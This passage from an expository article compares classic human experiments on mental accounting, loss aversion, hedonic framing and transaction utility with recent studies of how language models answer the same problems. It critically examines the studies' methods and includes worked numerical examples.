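*Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, by Brandon Yee and Krishna Sharma, covers eight biases in four somewhat newer models. For each bias, they ran every model 100 times with each of six investor profiles, for a total of 19,200 answers. The paper's figure of 24,000 also counts a fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose replies they excluded because they could not reliably parse them.

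They measured λ by offering coin flips that win some amount or lose $100. If the value function is a straight line on each side of zero, a subject who starts accepting when the win reaches $112 has a λ of 1.12. (The students of 1992 wanted $202.)

Their other measure of interest here is the disposition ratio. The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell shares that have gone up and hold on to shares that have gone down. It looks like mental accounting because each share seems to have its own account, with the purchase price as the reference point, and people dislike closing an account at a loss. The ratio is

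disposition ratio = P(sell a winner) / P(sell a loser).

A value of 1 means that past gains and losses make no difference. Yee and Sharma use 1.6 for people, based on several studies, including one of 10,000 brokerage accounts in which the ratio was 1.5.

| | λ, rational profile | λ, highest with a biased profile | Disposition ratio, rational profile | Disposition ratio, highest with a biased profile |
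|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.18 | 2.85 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.12 | 3.00 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 2.60 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.46 | 2.10 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| People (benchmark) | 2.25 | | 1.60 | |

Yee and Sharma conclude that language models have a built-in "rationality bias". The evidence is weaker than it looks, because their baseline model was given the profile of an analytical investor who decides by expected value, rather than left unprompted. Such an investor should have a λ of 1, so it is perhaps surprising that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 1.90. That is close to the average of 1.955 in the large meta-analysis of human estimates, and well above the 1.31 in a smaller one. Whether these models are less loss averse than people therefore depends a good deal on which people they are compared with.

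The loss-averse profile, which describes someone who finds losses particularly painful, raised λ considerably. GPT-4o mini's λ rose from 1.12 to 3.00, a third above the human benchmark, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's ended slightly below the benchmark. This is useful for simulating a loss-averse investor, but it is weak evidence about a model's own tendencies, since the models were told to behave this way.

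A disposition ratio of 1 would be neutral, so the paper's description of its ratios as "near-zero disposition effects" is misleading. At 0.06, a model is about 17 times as likely to sell a loser as a winner, which is a strong preference in the opposite direction from people's. This preference may be sensible, because the simulated shares differ in their average growth rates. A share that has done well is therefore a slightly better bet than one that has done badly, and a careful investor who had to sell something would usually sell the loser. Yee and Sharma attribute the difference from human behaviour to a lack of emotional attachment. They also report that their disposition results were unstable when they split the data in half.

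*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found the opposite. In its experiment, language-model agents traded an asset whose fundamental value was constant and known to all. They were markedly more likely to sell when they held a paper gain, even after controlling for what they expected prices to do. The two studies don't support a general claim that models have the disposition effect or lack it, because the results depend too much on the task and the prompt.

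Yee and Sharma offer one argument that their parameters reflect more than role-play. Across agents, λ from the coin flips correlates with the disposition ratio at 0.42, as prospect theory predicts. But they pooled all six profiles to calculate this correlation. A profile that makes an agent dwell on losses can raise both numbers, which would produce a correlation even if the underlying model had no stable trait.

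The fitted parameter also depends on how the profile is written. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared three ways of writing a five-step ladder of personas, with 10 agents on each step. Two moved the parameter across its full range, while the third, based on the Big Five personality traits, covered little more than half of it. Sampling temperature can add noise. Yee and Sharma's estimates were stable at temperatures up to 0.7 but noisy at 1, the setting Ross and colleagues had used. However, Ross and colleagues saw no significant change in strategy when they lowered the temperature to 0.

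### Consistency with some utility function

A regression will produce a λ even when a subject's choices are inconsistent, so economists also test whether any utility function could explain those choices. Under revealed preference, a shopper who buys one bundle when another costs less must prefer the one they bought. If these preferences never form a cycle, some utility function fits all the choices.

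In the bracketing experiment, the shopper has $12 to spend in each of two shops. Apples cost $1 and oranges $2 in the first shop, and the prices are reversed in the second. Suppose the shopper buys 2 apples and 5 oranges in the first shop, then 5 apples and 2 oranges in the second. In each shop, the other bundle would have cost only $9, so the shopper has preferred each bundle to the other. No utility function allows this if more fruit is better.

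The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such a contradiction is. To calculate it, we multiply every budget by a number e between 0 and 1 before working out what else the shopper could have afforded. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. Here it is 9/12, or 0.75, which means roughly that the shopper wasted a quarter of the money. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

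Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, asked an early GPT model to divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, gifts to others and consumption. Its choices were highly consistent, sometimes more so than people's. Changing the temperature or adding demographic details made little difference. But its consistency fell substantially, and much more than people's did, when they described the prices differently or replaced the continuous budget with a set of discrete options.

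The most thorough successor comes from Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, who tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4. They made each model answer with a single letter, A or B. Before a model writes anything, it computes a score for every possible next piece of text, and for models with downloadable weights Buchanan and Foster could read those scores directly. The scores u determine the odds through

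P(A)/P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B)/τ),

where τ is the temperature. This has the same form as a standard economic model of noisy choice, in which u is utility. So the gap in scores shows how strongly the model leans towards A, where a researcher working with people would have to infer that from many choices. For closed models they fell back on repeated sampling.

Each question offered two investment portfolios with an average return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. The fitted utility was

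V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where β now stands for risk aversion. Take a portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another with 12% and 35%. The riskier one adds 4 to the first term and 1,080 to the bracket, so a model chooses it only if β is below 4/1,080, or about 0.0037. Qwen 3 8B, with a β of 0.0031, would take it, and Ministral 3 8B, with 0.0114, would not. All 12 models were risk averse, and these two mark the ends of the range.

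Changing the wording of the prompt can shift β by more than that range. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact list, Ministral's β fell to 0.0043, near the middle of the models tested. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, a factor of 60, whereas the most and least risk-averse models had differed by a factor of four with the original prompt. The other models changed less, and Gemma 4 hardly changed at all. For at least some models, a fitted risk parameter seems to depend on both the model and the prompt.

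The models were consistent when the financial content determined the answer. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their preferences were rarely circular. But irrelevant details also affected their choices. When A and B were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one letter. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but the same bias affected real decisions. Among the seven models with downloadable weights, position alone decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios of about equal utility. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Letting four of the smaller models reason before answering increased the effect of position in all four.

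Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen β, either 0.0001 or 0.0045. On questions the model had not seen, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 respectively. These values are close to the targets. The paper says the 95% intervals contain both targets, but the printed standard errors put both just outside. A developer who can set β this precisely can decide how cautious a model is with portfolios, so a default value measured today may reflect little more than the fact that nobody has chosen one.

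In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found similar fragility in a game where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Most of the open models they tested offered nearly half, and the fitted dislike of inequality was stronger than in people. The models kept more for themselves when the decision was presented as a currency exchange. Giving them personas had less effect. Their written reasoning sometimes referred to the economics literature, so some of their answers may be recalled from a known experiment. In a job-search task with a series of decisions, the models' choices were harder to reconcile with any stable preference.

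### Passing every test while spending by label

The currency-exchange experiment comes closest to testing labels, but it changed what the task seemed to be about, not where the money came from. Neither Ross and colleagues nor Buchanan and Foster varied the source of the money in their prompts, so a model could pass all of their tests and still treat a refund differently from a salary.

Measuring loss aversion does not test whether a subject treats money as fungible. The coefficient λ compares losses with gains, and the value function v(x) depends only on the amount gained or lost, not on how the money is labeled. Whether their λ is 1 or 2.25, a subject may treat every dollar alike or spend every refund on dinner. The fitted curve is relevant to another part of mental accounting, because its shape determines whether grouping gains and losses changes their total value.

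Consistency is no better as a substitute. In the two fruit shops, the narrow bracketer ends up with four fewer pairs than the broad bracketer, yet both score a perfect 1 on the consistency index, because it treats each shop as a separate budget and checks only that the purchases don't contradict each other.

The index can fail to detect spending by label in the same way. A model might spend 10% of any salary and 60% of any refund on restaurant meals. Across a hundred salary budgets at different prices, a single ordinary utility function explains all of its choices, so it scores 1. It also scores 1 across a hundred refund budgets. Given a $300 salary budget and a $300 refund budget at the same prices, it spends $30 on meals from the salary and $180 from the refund. This violates fungibility, but the score for that pair is still 1 because both bundles cost $300, so a utility function that ranks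 them equally can explain the choices.

Varying prices and labels together can reveal the model's inconsistency, but only weakly. Suppose it has $300 of salary when meals cost $10, and a $400 refund when they cost $20, while everything else costs $1 a unit. It spends the salary on 3 meals and 270 units of other things, and the refund on 12 meals and 160 units. The refund bundle would have cost $280 at the salary prices, and the salary bundle $330 at the refund prices. The choices contradict each other because each time the model could have bought the other bundle and had money left over. The index is 280/300, or 0.93, which on its own looks like a minor inconsistency, even though the share spent on restaurant meals rose sixfold, from 10% to 60%.

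A simpler and more sensitive test is to keep the prices and the total fixed, change only the label, and compare what the model buys. The study of food benefits did much the same with people, comparing the effect of a dollar of benefits with that of a dollar of cash.

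## Adding up gains and losses

Hedonic framing means combining or separating gains and losses in whichever way feels best. The grouping shouldn't matter to someone who treats money as fungible, since $50 and $25 make $75 however they arrive. Thaler saw hedonic framing among friends who played poker in a motorhome on the way to and from a racetrack. Some reported their results from the two games and the track as one sum, while others reported them separately, and he could largely explain each person's choice by which version felt better. He also thought people might have preferences about how gains are grouped in their own lives, for instance between a salary of $35,000 and a salary of $30,000 with a guaranteed bonus of $5,000.

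His four rules come from the shape of the value function v. Let x and y be the sizes of two outcomes. A person can value each outcome separately, starting from zero, and add the two values, or combine the outcomes and value only the total.

- **Separate gains.** The curve for gains is steepest at zero and then flattens. A gain of y is worth v(y) by itself but only v(x + y) − v(x) on top of a gain of x, which is less. So v(x) + v(y) > v(x + y). Thaler's moral was not to wrap all the Christmas presents in one box.
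- **Combine losses.** The curve for losses also flattens, so a loss hurts less on top of another one: v(−x) + v(−y) < v(−(x + y)). A credit card does this by turning many small payments into one bill.
- **Cancel a loss against a larger gain.** Suppose x is the gain and y the smaller loss. Taking y off the gain costs v(x) − v(x − y), which is less than v(y) because the curve is flatter there. Loss aversion makes a separate loss of y hurt more than v(y). So v(x) + v(−y) < v(x − y).
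- **Separate a small gain from a large loss.** Now x is the gain and y the larger loss. By itself the gain is worth v(x). Set against the loss, it is worth the pain it removes, v(x − y) − v(−y). Keeping it apart is better only if v(x) is the larger of the two. Thaler called this the "silver lining" principle.

The first three rules follow from the shape of the curve, provided that losses weigh at least as much as gains. Whether the silver lining rule holds depends on the amounts. A small gain falls on the steep part of the gain curve, while the last dollars of a large loss fall on the flat part of the loss curve, which favours keeping the two separate. But loss aversion makes each dollar of the loss count for more, which favours combining them.

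### Mr A and Mr B

Thaler tried the rules on 87 students in a statistics class at Cornell. In each of four stories, two things happen to Mr A and one thing happens to Mr B, and both end up with the same amount of money. In the first, Mr A wins $50 in one lottery and $25 in another, while Mr B wins $75 in one. In the second, Mr A gets two letters on the same day, one from the federal tax authority saying he owes $100 and one from the state saying he owes $50, while Mr B gets one letter saying he owes $150. In the third, Mr A wins $100 in a lottery but damages the rug in his apartment and pays the landlord $80, while Mr B wins $20. In the fourth, Mr A spends $200 on car repairs and wins $25 in the office football pool on the same day, while Mr B spends $175 on car repairs.

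The values in the table use Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates from 1992, α = β = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. For the lotteries, 50^0.88 is about 31.3 and 25^0.88 is about 17.0, which add up to about 48.3, while 75^0.88 is about 44.7.

| Mr A, or Mr B | Apart (A) | Together (B) | Students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins $50 and $25, or $75 | 48.3 | 44.7 | A happier 56, B 16, no difference 15 |
| Owes $100 and $50, or $150 | −199.8 | −185.0 | A more upset 66, B 14, no difference 7 |
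| Wins $100 and pays $80, or wins $20 | −48.8 | 14.0 | B happier 61, A 22, no difference 4 |
| Pays $200 and wins $25, or pays $175 | −221.3 | −211.9 | B more upset 63, A 19, no difference 5 |

In each story, between 64% and 76% of the students gave the answer that fits Thaler's rule. The calculated values lead to the same answer for the lotteries, the tax letters and the rug. For the car they lead to the opposite answer, that Mr A should be more upset, because −221.3 is worse than −211.9.

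The answers also count against the version of hedonic framing in which people can freely rearrange outcomes in their heads. If they could, Mr A would add up the losses from his two tax letters and feel no worse than Mr B. Most of the students expected him to feel worse, so they must have assumed that he would keep the two losses separate. Thaler said that people may be unable to combine losses that arrive separately. His stories test which arrangement people think feels better, and they give little support to the idea that people rearrange outcomes themselves.

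### When a silver lining is worth keeping

With the 1992 estimates, the $25 from the football pool is worth 17.0 by itself, while using it to cut the loss from $200 to $175 removes 26.4 of pain. The exponent of 0.88 makes the loss curve nearly straight, so it hasn't flattened much by $200, and multiplying losses by 2.25 easily outweighs the small advantage of starting the gain from zero.

The value function gives the students' answer only if λ is below about 1.45 with the same exponent, or if the exponent is about 0.74 or lower with the same λ. Without either change, Mr A should keep a gain separate from his $200 loss only if the gain is smaller than about 67 cents. When α and β are equal, this threshold is a fixed share of the loss, here about a third of one per cent. For a $6,000 loss the threshold is only about $20, so Thaler's own example of a silver lining, a $40 gain beside a loss of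 that size, also fails.

Jarnebrant, Toubia and Johnson (2009) showed in *The Silver Lining Effect* that, for a general value function, separating a gain from a larger loss is best if the gain is below a threshold. This threshold rises with the size of the loss and falls as the person becomes more loss averse. Two experiments, one with money and one without, confirmed these predictions. So the rule holds for small enough gains, but the threshold can be very low.

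The students may have been less loss averse than the 1992 participants. The λ of 1.955 from the large meta-analysis is still too high to produce their answer about the car, but the 1.31 from the smaller analysis is low enough. They may also have been thinking of more than money, since winning the office pool may be fun in a way that a cheaper repair is not. Thaler cautioned that his analysis doesn't carry over directly to outcomes of different kinds, because winning $100 does not cancel a toothache.

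A person who followed the 1992 curve exactly would score only three out of four in any study that scores subjects by their agreement with the four rules. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) scored 2,058 Americans this way. It also offered only two answers per story, so people who saw no difference had to pick one.

The rug story is uncertain for language models too. Across nine models, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* reports values of λ between 0.88 and 1.59, fitted to choices between gambles and sure amounts. With an exponent of 0.88, a model would favour cancelling the $80 against the $100 only if λ were above about 0.92, and separating the $25 from the $200 only if λ were below about 1.45. Both cut-offs lie inside the reported range, so a model could answer differently from the students about the rug or the car while applying a value function consistently.

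### A loss after a loss

Thaler and Eric Johnson later looked for hedonic framing in outcomes that follow one another. They asked people whether losing $9 hurts more by itself or after losing $30. By the 1992 curve, the $9 loss hurts by 15.6 alone and adds only 11.7 if the person combines it with the earlier $30, so it should feel worse by itself. But 55% said it hurts more after the $30 loss, and only 13% said it hurts more by itself.

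Li and Feldman, in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, asked 253 Americans this question, and 86% said that losing $9 hurts more after an earlier loss. They also asked about losing $9 after gaining $30, and 82% said that the loss hurts more by itself, which is what we would expect if people cancel the loss against the gain. People seem able to soften a loss with an earlier gain, but an earlier loss makes them more sensitive to the next one. The sample does not look unusual. The study repeated 17 classic problems with 1,007 people in all, and Chambers (2025), in *Mental accounting under the microscope*, counts 11 as supported, three as mixed and three as unsupported.

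One explanation is that people combine only similar outcomes. *On the role of similarity in mental accounting and hedonic editing* (2022) proposes that they automatically put similar outcomes in the same mental account and dissimilar ones in different accounts. In six studies, people preferred to have similar losses close together in time and dissimilar losses spread out. They preferred the reverse for gains. This would explain why earlier tests of hedonic framing, which ignored how similar the outcomes were, gave weak support. It doesn't obviously explain the $9 question, where both outcomes are losses of money.

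### Four languages

Leng, of the University of Texas at Austin, appears to have done the first study devoted to mental accounting in language models. The 2024 conference proceedings contain only a one-page abstract, with a link to a longer working paper. The abstract omits the models' names, sample sizes and effect sizes, so readers can learn the direction of each result but not its size or reliability.

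Leng gave the models prompts in English, Chinese, Spanish and French. Their answers implied a human-like value function, including loss aversion, in Spanish and French but not in English or Chinese. When an outcome had several parts, the models did not use hedonic framing the way people do. Leng suggests this may be because the models are more sensitive to losses and less sensitive to gains.

That suggestion can explain only part of the result. As with the 1981 gambles, λ drops out when every outcome is a gain or every outcome is a loss, so it can't affect the first two rules. A subject that weighs losses more heavily has even more reason to cancel a small loss against a larger gain, so only the silver lining should disappear. If a model also showed no preference for separate gains, either its curve for gains was nearly straight or it was not using its value function to judge pairs. The Spanish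 and French results are more puzzling, because there the models had a human-like curve without the framing that should follow from it.

Leng also tested whether models treat consumption at the time of payment differently from later consumption. In all four languages, they distinguished the two much as people do. The human comparison is probably Eldar Shafir and Thaler's work on wine collectors, who can buy a case to drink years later and think of it as an investment, so they don't feel they have spent money. Leng takes the result as a sign that models can perceive transaction utility, the pleasure or displeasure of the deal itself. The connection seems loose, because transaction utility depends on how the price compares with a reference price, not on when the buyer consumes the purchase.

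When outcomes were spread over time, the models tended to separate losses as well as gains in every language except English. Leng contrasts this with people, who typically separate only gains, according to the abstract. If people also spread dissimilar losses apart, as the six similarity studies found, this description is too simple, and whether the models differed from people depends on which losses the prompts described.

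The last part of the study concerns the reasons that models give. Leng assigned them personas with different personality traits, cognitive skills and social and economic backgrounds, and connected persona, reasoning and decision in a probabilistic graphical model, a network in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the one before it. In an invented example, a careful persona mentions the total amount of money in 60% of its answers and a careless one in 20%. If the model concludes "no difference" in 90% of the answers that mention the total and 30% of the others, the careful persona reaches that conclusion in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of cases and the careless one in 42%. In this network, the 24-point gap is due to the difference in reasoning.

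Leng concludes from the models' reasoning that they may be more rational than people. This conclusion needs some caution, because a model's written reason is part of its output and may not be what produced its decision. A persona could change the explanation and the decision independently, and the two would still be correlated in the data. Leng proposes using the models to generate hypotheses about consumers, for example about periodic pricing. For that purpose, the reasons only need to be plausible enough to be worth testing on people.

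### Why the language of the prompt might matter

Other studies also find large effects of language. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models whether they would accept sums between €0.10 and €1,000 as compensation for an inconvenience. Switching from English to another language had by far the largest effect of any change to the prompt, even on a Llama model that hardly reacted to the other changes. The pattern of answers did not clearly fit the explanation that a model infers the local cost of living from the language.

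The training text could explain the differences between languages, since people writing in different languages may differ in their money habits and in how much economics they discuss. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports on a study in which Chinese prompts led to answers more concerned with relationships and context, and English prompts to more individualistic and analytical ones. But that contrast can't explain Leng's results on the value function, where Chinese and English fell on the same side. Developers probably tune and test models most in English and Chinese, which might push answers in those languages towards textbook economics, though no experiment has checked this.

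Translation alone could produce a difference. "Upset" has no exact equivalent in many languages, and a translator has to decide whether to turn dollars into euros and the American tax authority into a French one. Testing several independent translations of each story would show how much these decisions affect the answers. It would also help to ask speakers of each language the same questions, because the classic human results come mainly from American students, and an answer that would be strange from them could be ordinary among Chinese speakers.

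### Whose happiness the model reports

Thaler asked his students, "Would most people rather be A or B?" The students were predicting how others would feel, so one who personally saw no difference between $75 and $50 plus $25 could still pick Mr A. If a language model answers that Mr A is happier, it is likewise making a prediction about people, possibly an accurate one, and has not violated fungibility. It may treat both as $75 when it spends money itself. It could also be recalling the published answer.

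By the same reasoning, "no difference" is not necessarily the rational answer. The two men have the same money, but the question is about their feelings, and a model that answers from the totals alone may have misunderstood the question. An assistant needs to predict feelings well when it helps someone announce a bonus and a pay rise, but mostly needs to add correctly when it manages a user's budget.

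People can mispredict how gains and losses will make them feel. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, in *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error*, found that people expected losses in a gambling task to affect them more than equal gains. When they gambled, the losses hurt less than they had predicted. Training text presumably contains many such predictions, so a model could reproduce them faithfully and still misstate how people feel afterwards.

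*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* tried to measure models' own valuations by asking in the first person. The models rated how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy. When they rated each outcome in a separate prompt, the fitted exponents (α) for the nine tuned models lay between 0.01 and 0.37, compared with about 0.88 for people's choices. With a lower exponent, the value curve flattens faster, so separating gains adds more value. Two equal gains are worth 2^(1−α) times as much apart as together, which is 9% more at an exponent of 0.88 but 74% more at 0.2.

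That advantage nearly vanished when two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated all the outcomes in one prompt. Their exponents for gains rose from around 0.2 or lower to 0.98 and 0.96, so separating two equal gains adds only 1% to 3% to their total value. The single prompt also asked for a list of numbers, which might encourage evenly spaced answers. But the list format is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the exponents rose part of the way when the models rated outcomes one at a time and could see their earlier ratings. Thaler's stories also invite comparison, because they put Mr A and Mr B side by side. Models that value money almost linearly when comparing outcomes might judge the two men about equally happy, even if separate ratings made Mr A look much happier.

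It is also doubtful that such ratings can be added up. Gemini 3 Flash rated losses of £6 to £12 at about −26 on average and gains of £0.20 to £2 at about +38. Adding these would make a day with a £10 loss and a £1 win a fairly good one, at +12. But the model did not choose as if small gains outweighed larger losses. It took nearly every gamble with a higher expected value than the sure amount and few of those with a lower one. The study compared choice formulas for two models, and those built on the models' own ratings did not reliably explain their decisions better than those based on money alone. The study did not include ratings of how a user would feel, so it is unclear whether the models' predictions about people would follow the same curve.

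## Judging whether a price is a good deal

A purchase combines a gain (the good) with a loss (the money paid). Counting the two together feels better than counting them separately, so Thaler assumed that people don't usually experience the cost of routine shopping as a loss. But a price can still annoy them. He quoted a newspaper writer whose sister had just found out that she was paying $185 of the $235 monthly rent for a flat she shared with one other woman. The sister was unhappy even though the room was presumably worth $185 to her.

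Thaler therefore split the value of a purchase in two. Acquisition utility depends on what the good is worth to the buyer minus its price. Transaction utility is the pleasure or displeasure of the deal itself, and depends on the reference price (what the buyer expects to pay or thinks fair) minus the price paid. Let p be the price, p* the reference price, and p̄ the sum of money that the buyer would like exactly as much as getting the good as a gift. In its simplest form, the total value of the purchase is

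w = v(p̄ − p) + v(p* − p),

where v is the value function from prospect theory. A footnote adds a weight to the second term. At a weight of zero, only the good and its price matter, as in standard theory. Above one, the buyer is what Thaler called a pathological bargain hunter.

### A beer on the beach

Thaler tested the idea on executives who said they regularly drank beer. He asked them to imagine lying on a beach on a hot day, wanting a cold bottle of their favourite brand. A friend offers to buy one from the only place nearby that sells it, but only if it costs no more than the price they name. Some executives were told the place was a fancy resort hotel, and others that it was a small, run-down grocery store. The median price they named was $2.65 for the hotel and $1.50 for the store.

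The drinker gets the same beer on the same beach in both versions and never sees the hotel. Naming a low price can't win a discount because the friend doesn't bargain, so the drinker should state the most they would really pay. People still gave very different answers in the two versions after Thaler had explained this to them at length.

The formula can reproduce both medians. Suppose the beer is worth $3 to the drinker, who thinks $2.50 is normal at the hotel and $0.90 at the store. These three amounts are invented. With the 1992 estimates for v, the formula gives the following results for a $2 beer.

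| | Hotel | Store |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition utility, v($3 − $2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transaction utility, v(p* − $2) | 0.54 | −2.45 |
| Total | 1.54 | −1.45 |
| Highest acceptable price | $2.64 | $1.50 |

At the store the drinker turns down a beer worth $1 more than its price. Loss aversion is part of the reason, since paying above the reference price counts as a loss. Without loss aversion (λ = 1), the two maximum prices would be $2.75 and $1.95, and the gap between them would shrink from $1.14 to $0.80.

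Whether this is a mistake is debatable. A person may dislike being overcharged, and refusing to buy can be a sensible habit when sellers notice. But sellers can easily manipulate a reference price. Thaler suggested that the store's owner could install a fancy bar, and that some manufacturers print a high "suggested retail price" so that the actual price looks like a bargain. A person or model that responds to these cues will pay more for the same thing.

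Thaler thought that the reference price depends mostly on fairness, and fairness largely on the seller's costs. He asked business students what they would charge for a spare hockey ticket when the going price was $10. Most would charge a stranger $10. Most would charge a friend whatever they had paid: 65% would ask for nothing if the ticket had been free, 79% would ask for $5 if they had paid $5, and 69% would ask for $10 if they had paid $10.

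### Five dollars off a calculator

In Tversky and Kahneman's jacket and calculator problem, driving to another store saves $5 on a total of $140 in both versions, so people should make the same choice in both. The versions swap the prices of the two items, so the discounted calculator costs $15 in one and $125 in the other. The formula for the beer doesn't explain why people make the drive more often for the $15 calculator, because p* − p is $5 either way. People must be comparing the calculator's full price with its discounted price, not just considering the $5 difference.

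Tversky and Kahneman described this as a choice between accounts. The smallest account contains only the $5 saving and the inconvenience. Their respondents seemed to use a larger one that included the price of the calculator but not the jacket. Because v flattens as losses grow, going from −$15 to −$10 then feels like a bigger improvement than going from −$125 to −$120, though only about 32% bigger with the 1992 exponent. That may be enough to explain the responses if many people are close to undecided, but some shoppers probably think in percentages, and a third off sounds far better than 4% off.

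Price differences between shops also suggest that people try hardly any harder to save $15 on a $150 purchase than $5 on a $50 one. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study by John Pratt, David Wise and Richard Zeckhauser, who found that when one product costs twice as much as another on average, its price varies 1.86 times as much between shops. If shoppers put the same effort into saving a dollar on every product, this variation shouldn't grow with the price.

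Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, gave the problem to 7,228 people. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) compares those results and the original ones with a language model's.

| | Would travel, cheap item discounted | Would travel, expensive item discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 181 people | 68% | 29% |
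| Many Labs 2, 7,228 people | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5, 1,040 replies | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, answer options reversed | 100% | over 99% |

The human effect also appeared in the larger sample, but it fell from 39 percentage points to 17. If nobody would travel only for the more expensive item, then 32% of the Many Labs 2 participants would travel in both versions, 51% would travel in neither, and the remaining 17%, about one in six, would travel only for the cheaper item.

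In an early draft of their replication, Li and Feldman counted the result for this problem as a failure and suggested that the drive might now cost more than the $5 it saves. One reviewer, whose review accompanies Chambers's assessment, found this very plausible and argued that the result should then not count as a failed replication. The reviewer has a point, because if the drive costs more than it saves, people won't make it in either version whatever their mental accounts, and the problem can't detect the effect.

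### GPT-3.5 always makes the trip

Park and his co-authors had the opposite difficulty, because their model chose the trip in every reply to both versions of the problem. They used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that is now several generations old, and ran each version of the problem 520 times at a temperature of 1. The prompt asked for a single letter and ended with a checklist on the format. They could not run the statistical test they had planned because the answers did not vary.

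The same thing happened in six of the 14 psychology studies that Park and colleagues tried. They called it the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste and morality almost as uniformly as if each had one correct answer. They counted an answer as "correct" if at least 99% of runs gave it.

They then reversed the order of the options to see whether the model was just picking a position. Six of the nine uniform answers they checked stayed the same, including both answers about the drive. The model's description of its politics did not. It had called itself strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs, but with the order reversed it called itself strongly liberal in 99.3%, picking the last option on the list both times. So a uniform answer need not reflect a stable preference, but position does not explain the answers to the shopping problem.

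A shopper who treats money as fungible would take the trip both times if $5 were worth the drive, but so would a shopper who has learned that discounts are good and ignores the drive. The results don't show which of these the model resembles, because the discount was never small enough to make it refuse the trip.

The 520 identical replies also don't show that the item's price had no influence. The model's choice depends on the gap between its scores for the two options, and identical replies show only that the gap was large. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the lower-scoring option about once in 1,100 replies if the gap is 7, and about once in 160,000 if it is 12. If the gap were 12 for the cheap item and 7 for the expensive one, the model would favour the trip more strongly for the cheap item, as people do, but most experiments of this size would still record 100% for both.

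The 1,040 replies are repeated draws from one model, so they measure how consistently it gives an answer, not how a population would divide. Many Labs 2, by contrast, asked thousands of people with different incomes, cars and amounts of spare time. When Park and colleagues added random demographic details to the prompt for a moral dilemma, all 982 replies were still the same. Park and colleagues could not tell whether the uniformity came from the training text, from tuning, or from changes that OpenAI made to the model's inputs or outputs. Later experiments gave models personas for the savings problem too.

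A more informative experiment would vary the saving to find the smallest one for which the model chooses to make the trip. If that is $3 on the cheap calculator and $20 on the expensive one, the model's choice depends on the saving as a share of the price. If it is $3 on both, the choice depends on the dollar amount.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) varied hotel room prices in this way and estimated what models would pay for features such as a harbour view. These estimates measure only acquisition utility, because the study didn't tell the models what the rooms normally cost.

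### Old prices after inflation

Inflation provides another way to separate the value of a deal from the value of the good, because it can make an old price misleading without changing what anything is really worth. Money illusion is the tendency to judge amounts by the number of dollars (their nominal value) instead of by what those dollars can buy (their real value). Eldar Shafir, Peter Diamond and Tversky wrote a set of questions about it in 1997. In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) gave twelve scenarios from that set to six models: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Each model answered each scenario 10 times, always in a new chat, for a total of 60 answers per scenario.

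One pair of scenarios comes close to a test of transaction utility. In the first, all prices and incomes have risen by 25% in six months, and an armchair that a buyer had planned to get for $400 now costs $500. The armchair takes the same share of income as before, so the higher price should make no difference, but a buyer who still has $400 in mind will feel overcharged. The buyer was less likely to buy in 33% of the models' answers and 38% of people's. The second scenario was about selling a desk whose price had risen by the same amount, and 30% of the models' answers and 43% of people's were that the seller was "more likely" to sell. The models mostly gave the textbook answer that nothing had changed, but in a substantial minority of answers they still treated the old price as the reference.

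Ciganovic and colleagues classed two other problems as mental accounting. In the first, someone bought a case of wine years ago at $20 a bottle, and the same wine now sells for $75 at auction. The question is how much drinking a bottle feels like it costs.

| Answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 30% |
| $20 | 0% | 18% |
| $20 plus interest | 0% | 7% |
| $75 | 97% | 20% |
| It feels like saving $55 | 0% | 25% |

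An economist would say $75, because the owner could sell the bottle for that. The last answer counts only transaction utility, which is the $75 reference price minus the $20 paid. A quarter of people chose it and no model did, which fits poorly with Leng's suggestion that models perceive transaction utility. However, the question was about a feeling, and the models may have answered a different one about what the bottle is worth. Their 97% agreement on the textbook answer is therefore ambiguous in the same way as GPT-3.5's trips.

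In the second problem, two bookshops stock the same edition of Oscar Wilde. Store A bought its copies for $20 each, and its employee Tom sells 100 of them to a school for $44 each. Store B bought its copies a year later for $22 each, because of 10% inflation, and its employee Joe sells 100 to another school for $45 each. Adjusted for inflation, the two shops' costs were the same, so Joe made a dollar more per copy. Tom's nominal profit is larger, though, at $24 a copy against Joe's $23. The models chose Tom in 77% of their answers, and people chose him in 87% of theirs.

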